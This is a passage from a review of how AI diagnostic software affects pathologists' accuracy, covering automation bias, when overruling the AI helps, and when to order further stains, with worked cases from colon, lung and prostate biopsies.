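It's also unclear how much of this bias is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert. A pathologist who follows a wrong AI diagnosis might have followed a senior colleague's wrong note just as readily.

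### Lesions that the software doesn't mark

Errors of omission are harder to study because the pathologist takes no action that a researcher can observe. Eye tracking helps, but the relevant experiments again come from mammography.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a program from Lunit. The set included 14 cancers that the program hadn't marked. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

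The readers also looked around less. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That drop is about 6%, but the share of cancers they found fell by almost half, so less searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it wasn't suspicious enough, perhaps because the program hadn't marked it.

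Surprisingly, the program's false alarms seemed to help. On normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The program marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks had low scores, which may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

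So the readers suspected cancer less often on both kinds of mammogram. They may have missed some cancers because they were generally reluctant to recall women in the second round, rather than because they trusted the absence of a mark. Everyone read the mammograms unaided first, as in the tumour-percentage experiment, and the program was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, a far higher share than in practice.

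This kind of software helps by directing readers' attention, so searching the rest of an image less isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who read 150 mammograms with AI looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Searching less becomes dangerous when the software hasn't marked a lesion.

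#### Automated cervical screening

Cervical screening provides evidence on omissions that comes from pathology itself and is much larger in scale. In *MAVARIC*, a trial in Greater Manchester (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), laboratory staff read 48,271 slides twice. In the manual reading, a screener searched the whole slide for abnormal cells. In the automated reading, software picked out the fields most likely to contain them, and the microscope showed these to the screener. The samples date from 2006 to 2009, so the software predates today's AI.

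Automated reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate precancer or worse. In most of the missed cases, the software had selected fields containing the abnormal cells and the microscope had shown them to the screener, who didn't recognise the abnormality.

Automation bias could explain this if the screeners assumed that an unremarkable set of fields meant a normal slide. But they also read 60% to 80% more slides per day with automation, so they had less time for each. Many found the work more monotonous and preferred manual reading. They may also have found cells harder to interpret in isolated fields than in the context of the whole slide. The trial can't separate these causes.

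The software did much better when it worked alone on the easiest slides. One of the two systems in the trial classified 22% of slides as needing no human review, and these contained only 3.1% of the detected cases of moderate precancer or worse. A laboratory that adds a human check to automated selection therefore shouldn't assume that the person will catch every abnormality on the screen.

Later comparisons have been more favourable to automation. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,500 archived slides and found 20% more high-grade lesions with an automated system than with manual reading. But at the rate seen in the Manchester trial, only about 18 of 1,500 slides would show high-grade abnormalities, so the 20% difference may represent only a few women.

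*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* covered 0.7 million women, far more than the Manchester study. AI-assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading for moderate precancer or worse, with little loss of specificity, so automation doesn't seem to lead inevitably to the loss of sensitivity seen in Manchester.

In the same study, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had classified as normal. If they knew the AI's classification when they looked, some of this agreement could be automation bias, and only follow-up of the women or a blinded second reading would reveal any lesions that both the AI and the cytologists had missed.

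## When overruling the AI corrects errors and when it adds them

Being more sceptical of the software to counter automation bias helps only if the pathologist mostly doubts results that are wrong. The most detailed pathology data on over-reliance and under-reliance come from the crossover trial of the lung model PulmoFoundation, which Guo and colleagues ran separately from their prospective study.

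### The lung crossover trial

Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital each read the same 658 cases with and without AI, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Four had more than five years of experience in chest pathology and four had less. Half of the eight started with AI and half without, with four weeks between the two rounds. In the AI round, the screen showed the model's diagnosis but not its confidence, and the pathologists didn't know how the developers had built the model.

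| Task | Cases | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary lung cancer or metastasis (biopsy) | 129 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Benign or malignant (frozen section) | 99 | 76.8% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma (resection) | 270 | 90.1% | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| Organ where the tumour started (resection) | 160 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 95.6% |
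| All tasks | 658 | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |

All eight pathologists did better with AI. The four less experienced pathologists improved from about 76% to 88%, and the other four from about 91% to 95%. Median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds. The benefit was similar in the first round alone, when nobody had seen the cases before, so memory doesn't explain it.

Even so, no pathologist using AI matched the model's overall accuracy. The best reached 96.5%. That pathologist beat the model on the frozen sections, 99.0% to 98.0%, but the difference was one case.

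### How often the pathologists were right to disagree

The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them (77.5%). This rate overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI but adopted the model's error.

Those 12 readings are 0.2% of all assisted readings. The comparable figure that Rosbach and colleagues found for tumour-cell estimates is 7%. The lung figure is lower at least partly because the lung model was so rarely wrong. In 34 readings, the model was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, and the 12 readings are 35% of those.

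The opposite mistake was much more common. In 797 readings, the model was right and the pathologist had been wrong without its help. With the correct diagnosis on the screen, the pathologist got 473 of these right but was wrong again in 324 (41%).

The total number of times that pathologists departed from the model is not one of the trial's reported results, but it can be derived from the error tables:

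1. The model was right in 5,264 − 120 = 5,144 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong in 324 of these after also being wrong alone. In another 20, the pathologist had been right alone (32 such losses in the whole trial, minus the 12 in which the model was wrong). That makes 344 departures from a correct result.
2. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist matched its error in 93. That leaves 27 departures from a wrong result, of which 26 led to the correct diagnosis and one to a different wrong diagnosis.
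3. Altogether there were 344 + 27 = 371 departures, and the pathologist was right in 26 of them, or 7%.

The total of 371 departures from the AI agrees with the published adoption rate, since the other 4,893 of the 5,264 readings make up 93.0%. By the same derivation, the pathologists' departures were right most often when separating primary cancers from metastases (13 of 112) and least often when separating adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma (2 of 86).

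If the pathologists had accepted every result, 120 final diagnoses would have been wrong instead of 438.

The pathologists didn't record an opinion before they saw the model's diagnosis, so "lost" and "corrected" describe only differences between two sessions a month apart, and half of the pathologists did the assisted session first. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation, since following the AI can't explain the 20 readings where a pathologist was right alone but wrong with the correct answer on the screen.

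### How the choice of cases limits the result

For these cases, under-reliance clearly did more damage than over-reliance. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on how Guo and colleagues chose the cases.

The frozen sections came from operations in which the original pathologist had expressed doubt, for example by recommending a wait for the permanent sections. The set for separating adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma has the same numbers of cases, slides and tumours of each type as the group of consecutive patients in the prospective study, so it probably consists of those patients rather than cases picked for being easy.

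But by design, every case fitted one of the answers the model could give, so the trial included no out-of-scope slides, where a model can fail badly. The metastases came from the bowel, breast, kidney or liver, so none were melanomas, and the set for separating adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma contained no small cell carcinomas. The researchers also excluded cases without a definitive diagnosis, and the trial took place at a hospital that had supplied training slides.

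The model was also wrong on just 15 cases in the trial, only two of which were frozen sections. All eight pathologists saw the same predictions, so those 15 cases account for all 120 readings in which the prediction was wrong. The 77.5% could easily be quite different with another 15 cases.

The pathologists also found these 15 cases hard. Without AI, they were right in only 34 of the 120 readings (28%), compared with 83% across the trial, so it is unsurprising that they rarely caught the model's errors. But many pathologists would immediately recognise the error if a program labelled a granuloma normal because it had no category for granulomas. Overruling is more worthwhile on out-of-scope slides because the model is wrong more often and its errors are often easier to see.

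The pathologists also had less information than usual. They saw only H&E slides, whereas the reference diagnoses could also be based on immunohistochemistry, the permanent sections and clinical records. In routine practice, a pathologist who suspects a metastasis can check whether the patient has had bowel cancer. A pathologist with a stain that contradicts the model has a much better reason to overrule it than one who, as in the trial, has only taken another look at the same image.

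### When overruling pays

The effect of overruling on accuracy depends on three quantities:

change in accuracy = (e × c) − ((1 − e) × r)

Here e is the share of the model's results that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong results that the pathologist replaces with the correct diagnosis, and r is the share of correct results that the pathologist rejects. The formula compares the pathologist's final accuracy with what it would be if they accepted every result.

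In the lung trial, 2.3% of the model's results were wrong (e, 120 of 5,264). Pathologists corrected 21.7% of those errors (c, 26 of 120) but wrongly overruled 6.7% of the correct results (r, 344 of 5,144). Overruling therefore raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and lowered it by 6.5, so it fell from 97.7% for the model to 91.7% for the pathologists using it.

Overruling breaks even when the model's error rate, e, equals r ÷ (c + r). With the trial's values for c and r, that is about 24%, so pathologists who overruled in the same way would improve on the model only if it were wrong more often than that. But c and r would also change with the slides.

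Here is an invented example with a more perceptive pathologist, who corrects 60% of wrong results but also rejects 10% of correct ones. The same person reads 1,000 familiar slides and 1,000 from a new laboratory where the model does badly:

| | Familiar slides | Slides from the new laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the model | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong results the pathologist corrects | 18 | 180 |
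| Correct results the pathologist rejects | 97 | 70 |
| Net change in correct diagnoses | −79 | +110 |
| Accuracy if the pathologist accepts everything | 97.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy with overruling | 89.1% | 81.0% |
| Chance that a change of diagnosis is right | 16% | 72% |

The pathologist is equally good at spotting the AI's errors on familiar slides and on slides from the new laboratory. But the AI makes so few errors on the familiar slides that most of the pathologist's doubts about them are false alarms. The pathologist would therefore need a much stronger reason to change a diagnosis on a familiar slide than on one from the new laboratory.

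The formula counts every error equally, but in practice some errors often do more harm than others. Suppose missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Rejecting a "benign" result would then make sense whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A doubt that is right 16% of the time would be worth acting on, even though it would usually be wrong. The trial forced pathologists to choose a diagnosis, but outside a trial they could act on that doubt by ordering a stain.

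#### Using confidence to decide

After the trial, Guo and colleagues sorted the cases into three groups by the model's confidence. The accuracy in each group implies that all 15 model errors were among the 242 cases in the lowest-confidence group. The model was right on all 416 other cases, yet pathologists with AI gave about 187 wrong diagnoses on them.

Showing the confidence scores might have prevented some of those errors, though the researchers defined the groups afterwards and a wrong result on an unfamiliar slide can have a high score. Low scores also wouldn't have been a good reason to overrule the model by default, because even in the lowest-scoring group the model was 93.8% accurate, while the pathologists using it were 87.0% accurate.

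### Other pathologists compared with the AI alone

In the immunohistochemistry study by Leiby and colleagues, where four of the eight readers were in their first or second year of training, the assisted readers also remained well below the AI alone on every feature:

| Feature of the staining | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone | AI's answer adopted when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
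| Location in the cell | 68% | 70% | 79% | 34% |
| Intensity | 57% | 60% | 70% | 28% |
| Quantity | 52% | 56% | 68% | 21% |

These figures also give a rough test of whether the readers adopted the right suggestions. For location, adopting the AI's answer every time would have gained 11 points. Adopting it in a random 34% of disagreements would have gained about 3.8 points, and the readers gained 2. For intensity, random adoption would have gained about 3.6 points, and the readers gained 3. For quantity, it would have gained about 3.4, and the readers gained 4. The percentages are rounded, so small differences mean little, but there's no sign that the readers could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

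The lung pathologists did somewhat better. When their unaided diagnosis conflicted with the model's and one of the two was right, their assisted diagnosis agreed with the model's 59% of the time if the model was right and 35% of the time if the model was wrong.

Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, tested a smaller model, LitePath, with four pathologists who sorted 120 lung cases into primary cancers and metastases. Without AI, the pathologists made 70 errors in 480 readings. With AI, they corrected 67 of those errors but made 21 new ones. The two junior pathologists' accuracy rose from 78% and 77% to about 92%, and the two seniors' from 93% and 94% to about 98%.

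These pathologists seem to have been far more willing to accept help than those in the larger trial, who corrected only 54% of their own errors. It's unclear why. The paper describes the 21 new errors as AI-induced, but the count alone doesn't show that the AI caused them. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, 20 of the 32 comparable errors occurred when the model was right.

Half of the cases in the LitePath study were metastases, compared with about a quarter of the biopsies in the larger trial. The reader study in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* also deliberately balanced its diagnoses. How common a diagnosis is affects how often it helps to overrule a result. The three studies also aren't fully independent, because Hao Chen of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is a corresponding author of all of them.

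About 30% of the disagreements in the larynx study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues corrected a mistake, compared with 7% in the lung trial. The larynx model was wrong more often, which is when the formula predicts that disagreement will help.

### Radiologists with information the AI lacked

Pathologists often know things about a patient that the software doesn't, which might make them better than the software at the final decision. Pathology has no large experiment on this, but radiology does. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the clinical history, which the AI never had.

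The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's probabilities neither improved nor worsened them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. The radiologists' own probabilities moved towards the AI's, and their assessments got better when the AI was confident (a probability near 0 or 1) and worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors of reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its output as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same image. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight would only make its help less useful, but double-counting shared evidence can make the final decision worse than one made without AI.

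The radiologists also took longer with AI. The researchers calculated that most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. In the lung trial, pathologists without AI were less accurate and slower than those who had it, so that trial doesn't support leaving cases to pathologists without AI. But the X-ray experiment suggests that when a pathologist wants to overrule a result, it's useful to ask whether the objection rests on something the software didn't have, such as the history or another stain, or on a different impression of the same image.

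### How the reference standard changes the count

Whether a pathologist was right to overrule the AI depends on which diagnosis the researchers count as correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much this choice can matter by scoring the same decisions twice.

The readers were 51 Hungarian high-school students who looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays. The students gave an answer, saw the output of a deliberately imperfect program, and could then change their answer. The researchers first scored the decisions against the labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays. They then asked a radiologist and two radiology trainees to grade the images again. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify as healthy or arthritic, and relabeled five others from healthy to arthritic.

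| Share of assisted decisions | Original labels, 50 images | New panel, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Student accepted a wrong result (over-reliance) | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Student rejected a wrong result | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Student accepted a correct result | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Student rejected a correct result (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 11.4% |

Measured over-reliance fell by half without any change in what the students did. Leaving out the 23 uncertain images reduced it from 15.6% to 11.4%, and using the new labels for the remaining images then reduced it to 7.8%.

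Whether overruling helped also depends on the labels. Under the original labels (first column), the students rejected more correct results than wrong ones, so overruling made them 4.7 points less accurate than the program. Under the panel's labels (second column), it made them about 3 points more accurate. A researcher with the original labels would advise the students to trust the program more, while one with the panel's labels might advise them to keep questioning it.

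A simple rule can't settle the uncertain images either. Baltay and colleagues tried counting all 23 as healthy and then all 23 as arthritic. From their counts, over-reliance would be about 14% of decisions under the first rule, mostly from accepting the AI's false alarms, and about 21% under the second, all from accepting AI results that missed disease.

A study of high-school students grading knee images can't show how often pathologists over-rely on AI. It also isn't clear that the panel's grades are more correct than the original labels, because its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before they discussed the images (a kappa of 0.18). But the scoring problem applies to pathology as well, especially when the AI has learned from the same source of labels that researchers use to judge it. In the immunohistochemistry study, both sets of labels came from the Human Protein Atlas,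 a public collection of stained tissue images, so some of the AI's lead over the readers may come from having learned patterns particular to the atlas's scoring.

The lung trial has a more reliable reference, since many of its diagnoses rest on later sections, stains or clinical records. Even so, a few wrong labels could substantially change the count of times pathologists were right to overrule the model. If the reference were wrong in just three cases where all eight pathologists had rejected the model's diagnosis and agreed on the true one, that count would rise from 26 to 50. The researchers also left out cases that lacked a definitive diagnosis. These can't be scored, but they are probably among those where pathologists would disagree with the software most often.

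## Deciding when to investigate further

A pathologist who doubts an AI result can often check it with new sections, a stain or a colleague's opinion instead of looking at the same image again. But these checks take time and money, and no laboratory can investigate every doubt, so the pathologist has to decide how much doubt justifies investigating further.

### The testing threshold

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a rule for when doctors should treat a patient, test first or do neither. The doctor should do neither if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it's likely enough, and test only if the probability falls between these two thresholds. Pathologists already work this way above the upper threshold, since they don't usually stain an obvious carcinoma to prove that it's cancer.

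The lower limit, called the testing threshold, is the one that matters most for a doubtful AI result. If the test never gives a false alarm, the rule is to investigate when:

chance that the result is wrong × chance that the test reveals the error × harm avoided > cost of the test

The cost includes the pathologist's time, the delay for the patient and any tissue used up, as well as the price. Here are four invented cases, with everything converted to euros so that the two sides can be compared:

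| Doubt | Chance of error | Chance the test reveals it | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed carcinoma, with a few atypical glands on the slide | 20% | 80% | €20,000 | €3,200 | €100 |
| Missed carcinoma, with nothing suspicious on the slide | 1% | 80% | €20,000 | €160 | €100 |
| Missed harmless polyp | 50% | 90% | €20 | €9 | €60 |
| The same polyp might be an adenoma | 5% | 90% | €3,000 | €135 | €60 |

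Staining the atypical glands is clearly worthwhile. Cutting deeper levels to look for the harmless polyp isn't, even if the pathologist is certain that the software missed it, because finding it would avoid only €20 of harm. But a 5% chance of an adenoma is enough to justify the extra sections, because an adenoma is precancerous and can change when the patient needs another colonoscopy.

The second row is the hardest to judge. In *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies*, pathologists re-examined earlier biopsies from 87 men who had since been diagnosed with prostate cancer. In two of the men, the earlier biopsy contained a cancer that the first pathologist had missed. The rate among all men with a negative biopsy is presumably lower, since most of them don't have cancer. Both missed cancers were tiny and low-grade, so €20,000 may overstate the harm.

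False alarms from the test itself make a weak doubt even less worth pursuing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the full formula for the testing threshold, which in plain words is:

threshold = (false-alarm rate × harm of a false diagnosis + cost of the test) ÷ (false-alarm rate × harm of a false diagnosis + sensitivity × harm avoided)

The threshold for the carcinoma in the table is 0.6% if there are no false alarms. It rises to 2.2% if 5% of benign biopsies stain misleadingly and each false diagnosis does €5,000 of harm. The pathologist should then no longer stain a biopsy with a 1% chance of hidden cancer, but should still stain the atypical glands.

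The formula treats every test result as a yes or no. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this leads to too little testing when results come in degrees, as many do in pathology. A pathologist who had little suspicion beforehand can require a more convincing stain before diagnosing cancer, so there are fewer false alarms than the formula assumes.

This arithmetic is useful for setting a laboratory's rules and for noticing when a strong doubt concerns something that wouldn't change the patient's care, but nobody will do it for every slide.

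### Which doubts deserve a closer look

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, propose a list of situations in which pathologists should investigate or set aside the output of a prostate AI tool. Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and the evidence for individual items on it varies a lot.

The most direct evidence for investigating further concerns cases where the AI result disagrees with the pathologist's own reading. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI result, and a second pathologist reviewed cases with certain kinds of disagreement. The final report changed in 21 of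 386 cases, and five of the changes could have affected treatment.

Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade. In ten of those, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the software's. Disagreement between the two was a good sign that the grade was uncertain, but it did not reliably show what the grade should be.

Experts recommend investigating further when an AI result **conflicts with the clinical picture**, and their advice is the main support for doing so. The closest experimental support is the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the clinical history improved radiologists' assessments.

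There is some evidence for investigating outputs with **low confidence**, since the errors in the larynx and lung studies clustered among low scores. But a low score isn't a reason to ignore an alert. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Utrecht of Visiopharm's lymph node app, which outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow. In one node, the app had outlined part of a small metastasis in yellow and orange, its two lower levels of suspicion, but the pathologist overlooked it. The oversight is understandable, because slides had an average of seven yellow outlines, few of which mark cancer. Visiopharm warns that the colours don't represent confidence in the usual sense.

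Tissue outside the tool's scope is a well-supported reason to investigate further. For example, Olsson and colleagues tested a prostate program that made far more errors on rare or misleading tissue than on ordinary biopsies.

A value near a treatment threshold deserves attention because small differences between readings are common. In *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, uropathologists changed the grade group of 30 of 182 prostate cancers after seeing the AI result, and 11 of the changes were between groups 1 and 2. This boundary used to strongly influence the choice between surveillance and radical treatment, but Browning and colleagues note that newer guidelines have made it less critical. A laboratory therefore has to update its list of important thresholds when treatment changes.

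**A high-consequence diagnosis** is a reason to investigate further. If a false result could lead a surgeon to remove an organ, even a small chance of error may justify a stain. This reasoning is based on the probability of an error and the harm it would cause, not on an experiment.

### Choosing an action that fits the doubt

The best action is one that supplies the missing information. A specialist's opinion on a blurred scan is a waste of the specialist's time if the laboratory can simply rescan the slide. Saraf and colleagues suggest most of the technical remedies below, and the rest are ordinary pathology practice:

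| Cause of doubt | Action |
|---|---|
| The marked cells don't seem to fit the diagnosis | Turn off the overlay and re-examine them at higher power |
| Blur, missing tissue or a bubble under the coverslip | Clean or re-cover the slide if necessary, rescan it and run the software again |
| A fold, tear or crushed area | Recut the block or examine deeper levels |
| Staining too pale or too dark | Restain or prepare a new section |
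| A tiny lesion, or one at the edge of the section | Cut deeper levels |
| Cells that could be either of two types | Order immunohistochemistry |
| A predicted mutation | Order a molecular test |
| A borderline grade that no stain can settle | Ask a specialist |
| A result that doesn't fit the history, the scan or the site | Call the clinician |
| Doubt that remains after these steps | Report the uncertainty and, if useful, suggest another biopsy |

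A high grade from the software deserves particular suspicion when the tissue is damaged. In the test by Saraf and colleagues, some of whom work for the program's developer, the program graded 47 of 109 cancers too high and only five too low. It also assigned the highest grade group to two benign slides, one with a fold and one with a staining fault.

Running the same model again on the same image adds no evidence, because the same calculation on the same pixels normally gives the same answer. A program that is wrong on 5% of slides would still be wrong on 5% after a second run. If its mistakes were random each time, it would be wrong twice in a row on only 0.25%. A rerun makes sense after a rescan, because a sharper image contains new information. Running the model on a deeper section can also help, although a model that doesn't recognise an unusual type of cancer may well miss it there too.

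A different model may share the first one's mistakes, as the breast classifiers tested by Hernandez and colleagues did. A colleague's opinion is more independent if the colleague hasn't seen the AI result or the first diagnosis. In Articulate Pro, the second pathologist knew the first one's opinion. Browning and colleagues chose this design because pathologists usually consult each other this way, but it makes agreement less convincing.

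### A "normal" colon biopsy and watery diarrhoea

Suppose a patient has had watery diarrhoea for four months. The colonoscopy looked normal, and the software classifies the biopsies as normal too.

This history fits microscopic colitis, a treatable inflammation in which the bowel usually looks normal to the endoscopist, so the colonoscopy does little to support the AI result. In one form, collagenous colitis, the band of collagen under the surface is too thick. In another, lymphocytic colitis, there are too many lymphocytes among the surface cells. Evans and Snead note that the colon program IGUANA is known to be weak on both forms.

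If 100 of 1,000 such patients have microscopic colitis, and the program misses 30 of those 100 and correctly clears 810 of the other 900, then 30 of its 840 normal results (3.6%) are wrong. The first check takes only a minute or two, so it's easily worth doing even though that rate seems low.

The pathologist should look at the surface at high power, judge the thickness of the collagen band and estimate the number of lymphocytes per 100 surface cells. Biopsies from other parts of the colon help because the changes can be patchy. A trichrome stain makes collagen easier to see if the band is borderline, and an antibody against CD3 marks the T cells if the lymphocytes are hard to count. Deeper levels may help if the section cuts the surface at an angle, which can make a normal band look thick.

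If everything is normal, the report should say there is no evidence of microscopic colitis, because that answers the clinician's question better than "normal" does.

### A tumour-cell estimate near 25%

In the next case, a DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. The pathologist wrote down 20% before seeing the software's estimate of 28%, so the sample qualifies by the software's estimate but not by the pathologist's. The same difference wouldn't matter if the estimates were 60% and 68%, because both would be above the cutoff.

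Counting a small sample of cells can expose a gross error, but it can't distinguish 22% tumour cells from 26%. If a pathologist counts 100 cells and 22 are tumour cells, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 30%. Counting 1,000 cells and finding 220 would narrow the interval to about 19% to 25%. The real uncertainty is larger, because tumour cells grow in clusters and the cells in a few fields aren't a random sample of the slide.

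The requirement exists because the mutation is harder to detect when fewer of the sample's cells are tumour cells. If a mutation affects one of the two copies of a gene in every tumour cell, a sample with 20% tumour cells has the mutation in about 10% of its copies of that gene, and a sample with 25% has it in about 12.5%. The test gradually becomes less reliable as the percentage of tumour cells falls, so it is nearly as reliable at 24% as at 26%.

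The pathologist can usually avoid having to settle which estimate is right by marking a tumour-rich area for microdissection. This takes some staff time and uses a little tissue, but it improves the sample either way. If there isn't a richer area, another block may have more tumour.

If this is the only tissue, the laboratory may still decide to go ahead. The pathologist should then tell the molecular team that the percentage is borderline, so that they don't report a negative result as firm evidence that the mutation is absent. This problem would affect a clearly positive result much less.

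### Small atypical glands in a prostate biopsy

Three small, crowded glands in a prostate biopsy core might be a small area of cancer or benign glands that resemble it. When the evidence is too weak to diagnose cancer, pathologists call the finding atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). Men with ASAP are more likely to have cancer found on their next biopsy.

The best information about how software handles such glands comes from *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (Perincheri, Levi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, some of whom worked for Paige, ran Paige Prostate on 1,876 cores from 118 patients at Yale. The software disagreed with the original report on 80 cores. Two specialist pathologists reviewed these, mixed with 30 other cores, without knowing the software's result or the original diagnosis. Where disagreement remained,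 they looked at the core again with the software's highlight on the screen.

| Disagreement | Explanation | Cores |
|---|---|---|
| Software cleared a core reported as cancer or atypical | The lesion wasn't on the scanned section | 19 |
| | The scan was unreadable | 16 |
| | The software missed atypical glands | 6 |
| | The software missed a carcinoma | 5 |
| Software flagged a core reported as neither | A reviewer also saw atypical glands | 16 |
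| | A reviewer saw atypical glands only after seeing the highlight | 6 |
| | The reviewers still saw no atypical glands | 10 |
| | The core had no prostate glands | 2 |

Most of the apparent misses came from problems with scanning rather than from how the software interpreted glands. The laboratory had stained three levels of each core, but the researchers scanned only one, and 19 lesions were on the levels they didn't scan. All 16 unreadable scans came from cores with cancer, and the software warned about only seven of them. The remedies would have been to scan the other levels and rescan the unreadable images.

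The glands in the true misses often needed further workup anyway. For five of the six cores with atypical glands, at least one reviewer wanted immunohistochemistry. In one of the missed carcinomas, both reviewers saw atypical glands and would have requested deeper levels, which turned out to contain 2 mm of cancer.

The false alarms can be useful too. In 16 of the 34, a specialist who hadn't seen the alert also found atypical glands, which would be a reasonable basis for ordering a stain. In another six, reviewers recognised the atypical glands only after seeing the highlight, which may have drawn their attention to something real or may have influenced their judgement. Perincheri and colleagues counted all 22 as correct alerts, which helped raise the positive predictive value from 92.9% to 97.9%. But they didn't stain these cores, so nobody knows how many of the alerts pointed to cancer.

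da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, did follow up such alerts, at a Brazilian hospital. This study also had researchers from Paige. The software flagged 39 specimens that two pathologists had agreed were benign. After new sections and stains, 11 of the 39 (28%) turned out to contain cancer or a lesion that needed further action. Another 27 were benign, mostly shrunken glands (atrophy), and one was a data-entry error.

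The 28% chance that staining will find something is well above the threshold in the first table. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because all 11 lesions measured less than 1 mm and nine were in the lowest grade group, for which many men have surveillance instead of treatment. Finding such a lesion can help a patient, but it can also lead to years of monitoring for a cancer that would never have harmed him.

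#### When the software doesn't flag the glands

The figures from Articulate Pro suggest that it would be a mistake to skip the stain just because the software raised no alert. In the two phases where Browning and colleagues measured the software's accuracy, pathologists reported about 55 cases as ASAP, and the software raised no alert for 15 of them. It raised no alert for only two cases with cancer. Its negative results were therefore least reliable for the glands that pathologists find hardest to classify.

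In one case from the study, a pathologist saw a tiny focus and thought it was probably benign. The pathologist considered a stain but intended to report the case as benign because the AI result was still to come. The software flagged the focus, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. If the software hadn't flagged it, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain and might have missed the cancer.

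The pathologist should decide whether to order the stain based on how the glands look, and treat an alert as an additional reason to order it. The first step is to examine the nuclei at high power and check whether the patient has had hormone treatment, because this changes how the glands look. It's best to stain sections that the laboratory has already cut and kept, as Yale does with two of its five levels, because a new cut may miss a tiny focus.

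The usual stains show basal cells, which surround benign glands but are absent around most cancers. Some benign glands have few basal cells, so a missing layer supports a diagnosis of cancer only if the glands also look malignant. If the stains don't settle the question, the pathologist can ask a urological specialist and, if doubt remains, report atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP).

### The cost of investigating too much

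Ordering a stain takes pathologists' time as well as money. An audit in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* found that pathologists spent an average of 17.9 minutes on a prostate case without immunohistochemistry and 33.4 minutes on one with it. The cases that needed stains were presumably harder to begin with, so the stain doesn't account for the whole difference.

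Second opinions can also take a lot of time. In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, the study's rules required a second pathologist to review 142 of the 386 cases. Twenty-one reports were changed, roughly one for every seven reviews, and only one in 28 reviews led to a change that might affect treatment. The third hospital gave up on this phase because the reviews and data entry took too long. A rule that sends more than a third of cases to a colleague is probably too strict for routine work.

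#### Trials of AI and staining

AI can also reduce the number of stains. The Utrecht lymph node trial, CONFIDENT-B, covered 190 specimens and alternated every two weeks between reading with and without AI. Pathologists stained every specimen in which they saw no metastasis, at about €25 per stain. Among patients with metastases, they needed stains to find them in 10 of 25 cases with AI and 15 of 34 without it. That difference is small and could easily be chance. It became statistically significant, with a 32% lower risk of needing stains, only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases. The adjustment is reasonable because the group with AI happened to have more of the smallest deposits.

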